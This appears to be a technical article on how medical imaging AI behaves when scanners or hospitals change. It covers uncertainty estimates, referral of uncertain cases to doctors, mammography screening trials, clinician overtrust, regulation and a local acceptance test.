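The tests included real changes of hospital or scanner as well as artificial changes. For brain lesions, Li and colleagues trained the network on scans from one scanner and tested it on 565 scans from 12 others. About six labelled scans were enough for stable estimates of three-dimensional outlines. The accuracy estimates could be good enough to show a large drop in performance. Sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the network detects, often matters more to a hospital than accuracy. An average error of 16 points in estimating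 sensitivity is too large for most decisions.

All these methods assume that confidence is related to correctness in the same way on the new scans. Li and colleagues write that no general guarantee is possible without such an assumption, and that the labelling rules and patient population should also stay the same. Silent failures break the assumption. If a brighter scanner raised average confidence from 90% to 95% but reduced accuracy from 84% to 70%, the difference of confidences would give an estimated accuracy of 89%, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the network had improved.

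*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another approach, importance weighting, which gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose a network is right for 90% of patients under 60 and for 80% of older patients. If 80% of the new patients are older, the estimated accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82%. This works when the mix of ages changes but accuracy within each age group stays the same. If a new scanner made the network less accurate for both groups, the estimate would still be 82%. The paper develops a method for cases in which the patient population changes and the data also become faulty.

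Dombrowski and colleagues describe reverse classification accuracy, which checks a network's outline of a new scan without using the network's confidence. A program trains a small model on the new scan, treating the network's outline as correct, and then tests that model on reference scans outlined by experts. If the network's outline was good, the small model should do well on at least some of the reference scans. The method could fail if the new scan looks too different from all of them.

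A small labelled sample is the best check on any of these estimates, and Li and colleagues recommend one after a severe change. If the accuracy is 84%, a random sample of 100 scans measures it to within about seven percentage points. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer labels, in which experts examine only the scans that a classifier most confidently identifies as new. This can show whether the change is harmful, but it cannot measure the network's overall accuracy because the scans are not a random sample.

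## Using the warnings in clinical decisions

Different people respond to a flag on one scan and an alarm about hundreds of scans. A radiographer, who operates the scanner, can repeat a blurred scan, and a radiologist can read a scan for which the network's predicted uncertainty is high. If the network gives wrong answers on every scan from a new machine, the network's manufacturer usually has to correct it, and the hospital may have to stop using the network until then.

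| Decision | Warning that supports it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the scan | High data uncertainty, with noise or movement that staff can see | Radiographer, with a doctor's agreement if the scan uses radiation |
| Send the case to a person | High total uncertainty, or disagreement between networks | Radiologist |
| Withhold the estimate | Scanner settings or image features outside the range the hospital has tested | The software, under a rule set by the hospital |
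| Reset the threshold, recalibrate or retrain | A change across many scans, confirmed with labelled cases | Manufacturer and the hospital's imaging physicist |
| Decline to use the network at the site | Too many errors, or a bias, in local labelled cases or reference measurements | The doctor or committee in charge of the service |

Predicted uncertainty can justify a second look at a scan, but it is not reliable enough to justify retraining or rejecting a network.

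### Repeating a scan or withholding an answer

Repeating a scan reduces only random error. In the earlier example of three networks measuring one voxel, the total variance of 0.0034 consisted of a data part of 0.0020 and a model part of 0.0014. If the radiographer repeats the scan and the software averages the two, the data part halves and the model part stays the same. The total variance falls to 0.0024, and the standard deviation from 0.058 to 0.049. Further repeats cannot bring the standard deviation below 0.037, the square root of the model part.

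This calculation assumes that the data part measures noise, which is not always true. The repeat scan tests that assumption. If averaging the two scans hardly lowers the uncertainty, noise was probably not the main cause, and a third scan would waste the patient's time.

Withholding the estimate makes sense when a plausible wrong number could do more harm than no number. The myelin network that had not trained on a particular MRI sequence gave estimates that were about a third too low but varied very little between sessions, so doctors would have had no reason to doubt them. A program that checks the sequence name could have blocked the estimates, although someone would then have had to assess the patient's myelin another way.

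### When to refer a case

To decide how many cases to refer to a doctor in selective prediction, developers sort labelled test cases by uncertainty and count the errors that remain as they refer more of the most uncertain ones. Plotting the error rate against the share of cases the network answers gives a trade-off curve. The table shows four points on such a curve for 1,000 imaginary scans. It assumes that a review costs €20, an error costs €300 on average, and the doctor corrects every error.

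| Answered by the network | Sent to a doctor | Errors left | Error rate of the answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 10% | €30,000 |
| 800 | 200 | 40 | 5% | €16,000 |
| 600 | 400 | 15 | 2.5% | €12,500 |
| 400 | 600 | 6 | 1.5% | €13,800 |

Reviewing the first 200 referrals catches 60 errors, the next 200 catches 25, and the last 200 catches only 9. The last 200 reviews cost €4,000 and prevent errors that would have cost €2,700, so the hospital should stop at 400 referrals.

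The same reasoning gives a rule for a single case. If p is the probability that the network's answer is wrong, the hospital should refer the case when

p × (cost of an error) > cost of a review

With these costs, the limit is 20/300, or 6.7%. If the doctor would be wrong in 3% of such cases, a review lowers the error rate only by the difference between the network's rate and the doctor's, so the limit rises to 9.7%.

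A missed disease usually costs more than a false alarm, so a single uncertainty threshold for review is rarely enough. Suppose a missed cancer costs €10,000, a false alarm €500 and a review €20. The network's answer should then be accepted without review only if the predicted probability of cancer is below 0.2% or above 96%. The entropy is 0.02 bits at the lower limit and 0.24 bits at the upper, so a single entropy threshold would either miss too many cancers or send too many clear positives for review.

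The rule depends on the predicted chance of error, p, being accurate. Suppose a review costs €20, an error costs €300, and a hospital applies the network to 1,000 scans from a new scanner. The network predicts a 4% chance of error for each scan, which is below the 6.7% limit, so no doctor reviews them. If the true error rate is 12%, the errors cost €36,000 instead of the expected €12,000, while reviewing every scan would have cost €20,000.

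Recalibration with local labelled cases would raise the estimated probability of error from 4% to 12%, and the rule would then send these scans to a doctor. But if higher uncertainty no longer means a higher chance of error at the new site, recalibration will give all cases about the same probability of error. The rule will then refer every case or none, so the network's uncertainty will save no work.

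### Early tests of referral

In 2020, two groups showed how much selective prediction could gain on data similar to the training data. Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment*, trained a network to output two amounts of evidence for each chest X-ray, e₊ for an abnormality and e₋ against it. The uncertainty is

u = 2 / (e₊ + e₋ + 2)

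The predicted uncertainty, u, is 1 when the network has no evidence. If the amounts of evidence for and against an abnormality are both 9, u is only 0.1, although the probability of an abnormality is 50%. A low u therefore means that the network has a lot of evidence, which may still conflict, so a hospital would also need to look at the probability.

The network's average AUROC for five findings was 0.86 on 565 X-rays from a cancer screening trial, with the majority of three readings taken as the correct answer. The average rose to 0.91 without the most uncertain quarter of the images and to 0.93 without the most uncertain half.

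Part of this gain comes from leaving out difficult images, and the study did not measure how well doctors would have done on them. Another result suggests that the referred images may be hard for people too. On 689 X-rays from a different collection, the average uncertainty was 0.41 where a panel of four radiologists had overturned the original label and 0.16 where they had kept it. Some of the overturned labels were wrong only because a program had misread the written report, but others involved subtle or unusual disease.

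In *Estimating Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Cardiac MRI Segmentation* (2020), Ng, Guo and colleagues used uncertainty to choose which heart outlines a person should check. They trained ten networks on scans of 4,173 volunteers and measured uncertainty as the average distance between the networks' outlines and the combined one. They called an outline poor if it was further from the expert's outline than two experts' outlines typically are from each other, which is a little over 1 mm for the left ventricle.

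A reviewer who used uncertainty to choose which images to check would have had to check 48% of them to reduce poor outlines of the left ventricle's cavity to 5% of the images. The figure was 38% for the left ventricle's muscle and 31% for the right ventricle. If the reviewer had chosen images at random, they would have had to check about 75%. This implies that about a fifth of the outlines were poor to begin with, so a reviewer with a perfect warning would have had to check only about 15%. The uncertainty warnings therefore also flagged many good outlines.

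A simple rule of checking the top and bottom slices of the heart first, where networks tend to make more errors, also did fairly well. It would have required reviewing 59% of the images for the muscle, compared with 38% using uncertainty. Ng and colleagues estimated that using uncertainty would save about 940 hours compared with random checking in a study of 10,000 people. They calculated this from typical outlining times and did not time any reviewers.

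In one study, the uncertainty warning failed on the most degraded images. Uncertainty rose at first as noise or blur was added, but fell again at the highest strengths because the networks confidently labelled the whole image as background. The study suggests adding simple checks of the result, such as flagging any that gives a left ventricle volume below 50 mL.

### A new site may need a new threshold or a new network

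Selective prediction helps little when a network no longer separates diseased from healthy images, as *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study trained ensembles of five networks to recognise abnormal endoscopic images of the digestive tract. The AUROC was 0.994 when 6,746 images were split at random into training and test sets, but 0.723 when the networks trained on 837 images of one resolution and were tested on 5,909 images of other resolutions.

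The change in resolution explains only part of that drop. The random division left nearly 5,400 images for training, over six times as many. Image size may also vary with the device or body part, as Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues acknowledge. Their collection did not record which images came from the same patient, so the random test may also have been too easy.

The table shows the result of letting the ensemble answer only the most confident quarter of the images with changed resolution.

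| | All images | Most confident 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Abnormal images detected | 46.1% | 61.1% |
| Normal images recognised | 84.5% | 98.5% |

In the quarter of images that the ensemble was most confident about, it still missed 39% of the abnormal ones. Based on the figures Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues report, about 36% of that quarter was abnormal, so about 18% of the confident "normal" answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of the confident "abnormal" answers. This contradicts their conclusion that selective prediction reliably picks out normal cases. A hospital that used the network to clear normal patients without a doctor would have relied on the less trustworthy of its two answers.

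Recalibrating the probabilities by temperature scaling with a constant of about 3, which turns a probability of 95% into one of 73%, reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 percentage points to about 4, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.72. With this correction, the cost rule would work properly and send most of the images to a doctor. The developers would have to retrain the network on images of other resolutions to reduce the number of referrals.

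In a British trial run, by contrast, the network still ranked the cases well and only the threshold was wrong. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites in London without using its answers for patients. They had set its threshold on mammograms from 2016. After about two weeks in 2023, they found that the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for more tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

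The AUROC was still 0.98, as on the older data, so the researchers raised the threshold. The system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human readers' 4.7%. The number of recalls gave an early warning without any diagnoses, but only the later diagnoses could show that the system still ranked cases as well as before. With 73 cancers among 9,266 women and large week-to-week variation, a moderate loss of accuracy would have been hard to notice.

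### Simulated and measured savings in mammography

Breast screening provides the best evidence on referral because the programmes are large and record which women turn out to have cancer. In many countries two radiologists read every mammogram, and most mammograms are normal. A network that could safely read even a third of them would save radiologists a lot of work.

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a 2025 study in the journal *Radiology* in which Verboom and colleagues tested this idea. Their system estimates the probability of cancer and separately measures uncertainty as the entropy for the most suspicious region. When the uncertainty is low, the system decides alone whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The researchers used half of 41,469 past Dutch exams to set the thresholds and the other half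 to test them.

The system was certain about 38% of the exams. Under this strategy, screening would have found 6.6 cancers and led to 23.6 recalls per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 cancers and 23.9 recalls with two radiologists. The system's AUROC was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the rest, so its uncertainty identified exams that it read less well. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result and would have benefited less from the automation.

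These results are simulated, and the thresholds came from the same screening unit as the test exams, so the study does not show what would happen with a new scanner. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the savings would differ in the United States, where only one radiologist usually reads each exam. The system would have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist, and according to Verboom, most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

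The largest study of a similar approach in routine use, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. The software tagged exams with very low suspicion scores as normal and warned radiologists if they had judged an exam with a very high score to be normal. It did not flag the rest. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. They chose exam by exam whether to use the software, so the researchers had to correct statistically for differences between the two groups.

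Radiologists still read every exam. The widely quoted 56.7% reduction in reading would apply only if nobody read the exams tagged normal. The programme would then have missed 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 such exams.

Normal exams are also quicker to read. On average, radiologists spent 39 seconds on an exam tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. Skipping 56.7% of the exams would therefore save only about 43% of the reading time.

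*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a prospective Spanish trial with 31,301 women. The AI classified low-risk exams as normal, and two radiologists read the others with its help. The same women's exams also went through standard double reading. The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading, but it recalled 14.8% more women and did not meet the trial's criterion for recalls. The AI selected exams by their risk of cancer, without a separate measure of uncertainty.

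In Sweden's randomised MASAI trial, software sent about 90% of exams to one radiologist instead of two, which reduced the reading workload by 44.3%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the GEMINI study, using software as an extra reader found more cancers but in practice added 6% to the workload. A different workflow would have reduced the workload by 44%, but it was tested only in a simulation.

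| Study or programme | Change in workload | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Verboom and colleagues, Netherlands | −38% | Simulation with past exams |
| Eisemann and colleagues, Germany | −56.7% | Simulation; radiologists read every exam |
| Spanish trial | −63.6% | Count of readings; standard reading also took place |
| GEMINI, triage | −44% | Simulation |
| GEMINI, extra reader | +6% | Live use |
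| MASAI, Sweden | −44.3% | Randomised trial |
| Danish national programme | −33.5% | Routine use |

None of the measured savings came from a separate uncertainty score. Verboom and colleagues call for further research, ideally a prospective trial, to find out how much reading time their method would save.

A woman with a very low risk score can still have cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 70% of Norwegian exams that an AI system scored as most normal included 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 34.5% of those that appeared between screening rounds. Radiologists had not detected the second group at screening either, so automatic clearance would not have reduced their detection, but the women would still have received a falsely reassuring result.

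### How clinicians respond to the warnings

The cost rule assumes that doctors examine flagged cases carefully and correct the errors. Experiments suggest that showing doctors the AI's uncertainty changes their behaviour, but not always for the better. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less often and took longer when it displayed low confidence. High confidence slightly increased their trust and slightly reduced their performance, probably because they relied on the AI too much.

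The absence of a flag can have the same effect as a display of high confidence. In the German study, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 exams tagged normal when at least one of the two readers used the AI software, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither did. Overtrust could produce this difference, but so could the radiologists' choice of which exams to read with the software. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference is also barely larger than chance would explain.

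*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) measured how often 51 participants accepted an AI's wrong answers. On images with a clear correct answer, they did so in 7.8% of readings. All of these wrong answers were missed diseases, but the AI had raised no false alarms on these images for participants to accept. With the original labels and all 50 images, the estimate was 15.6%, which shows how much measured overtrust can depend on the reference standard.

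Doctors can also recognise a finding correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents with misleading estimates of breast cancer risk. The residents changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. A hospital that checks only whether doctors describe an image correctly would miss these errors.

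*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that wrong AI guidance led examiners to change their decisions incorrectly in 16.4% of cases. The examiners were less confident in those cases, and the AI's assessment was often unstable. Showing examiners this instability might have prevented some of the errors, but the study did not test this.

Clinicians may also start to ignore warnings if they see too many. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust in an AI after seeing it make mistakes. In the German study, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings about exams they had first judged normal, and they rejected just over half of the warnings. Those they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only follow-up can show how many of the rejected warnings were correct.

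Showing a warning only after the radiologist's first reading may reduce overtrust. The German radiologists read suspicious exams without help and saw a warning only if they had called the exam normal, so the AI could not influence their first opinion. Exams tagged normal lacked this protection because the tag was visible in the list before anyone opened the images.

Korreman and Ren (2025), in *Understanding and leveraging uncertainties in autosegmentation for radiotherapy*, warn that detailed uncertainty maps of tumour outlines can overload doctors with information. Some of the uncertainty may be no larger than the normal disagreement between experts, and correcting the outline in those places would waste time. They also ask who is responsible if a doctor overlooks a flag, and whether the hospital should store the uncertainty map and the doctor's response in the medical record. Storing both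 would at least let the hospital check whether staff act on the flags.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Screening rules can prevent a hospital from using selective prediction even if the network is good enough. Germany's national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, and Britain's screening programme also requires two human readers. Kelly and colleagues note that even if the rules changed, a second human reader would still have to be available for exams the software cannot process.

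The European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, monitor it after sale, and design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act does not specifically require an uncertainty for every answer. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, but existing rules on medical devices already require surveillance after sale. The manufacturer in the German study monitored its predictions live in line with those rules.

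In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes to a device in advance by submitting a plan that describes the changes, such as retraining, and how it will test them. This matters for domain shift because a hospital should not retrain or alter an approved device on its own. In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers monitoring their performance after release.

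Joint advice from radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand in 2024 included monitoring AI tools after purchase. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations on AI, gives a good reason for local tests. AI generally did better than radiologists in reader studies, but only matched past readings from routine screening.

### An acceptance test for a new site

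A hospital can run an acceptance test before it lets a network handle any case without human review. For example, the hospital might tolerate errors in at most 2% of unflagged cases.

1. **Run the network silently.** For several weeks, the software records its estimates and uncertainties without showing them to doctors. Staff compare the scanner settings with those in the training data, and the rates of positive answers and flags with those the manufacturer reports.
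2. **Label a random sample of local scans.** Experts label flagged and unflagged cases without seeing the network's answers. The hospital then divides the patients into two groups, one for setting thresholds and one for testing.
3. **Reset the thresholds.** The manufacturer and the physicist use the first group to recalibrate the uncertainty and apply the cost rule, then fix the thresholds before they look at the second group.
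4. **Count the errors among unflagged cases.** If experts find no errors in 150 unflagged test cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. If they find one error, it needs about 240 cases to reach the same conclusion.
5. **Measure bias.** For a network that measures tissue, staff scan a phantom and also scan some patients on both the old and the new scanner. With the measurement noise of 0.05 used in earlier examples, 20 patients would reveal an offset of 0.05 at about three standard errors. Some of them should have unusual values. For CT, a phantom avoids the extra radiation.
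6. **Report the results by scanner and patient group.** In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the AI would have recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer. Small groups need a clear statement of what remains unknown. Ten unflagged cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

The hospital should write down its limits before the test, so that nobody adjusts them to suit the results.

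| Result at the new site | Decision |
|---|---|
| Few errors among unflagged cases and a manageable number of flags | Let the network answer unflagged cases |
| Good ranking of cases, but too many or too few flags | Reset the thresholds and test again on new labelled scans |
| The same offset in patients scanned on both machines | Withhold estimates from that scanner until the manufacturer corrects them |
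| Many confident errors, even after recalibration | Ask the manufacturer to retrain the network, or decline to use it |

When a network moves to another institution, Korreman and Ren recommend checking the quality of its uncertainty estimates as well as its outlines. A network that is accurate enough to assist a doctor may still have uncertainty estimates too poor for choosing which cases the doctor sees.

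After release, experts should keep labelling a small random sample of unflagged scans, because reviewing only the flagged ones cannot reveal errors that triggered no warning. The hospital should also repeat the test whenever the scanner, the protocol or the software changes. During the 20 months of the German study, the manufacturer updated the software ten times and replaced the AI models three times.
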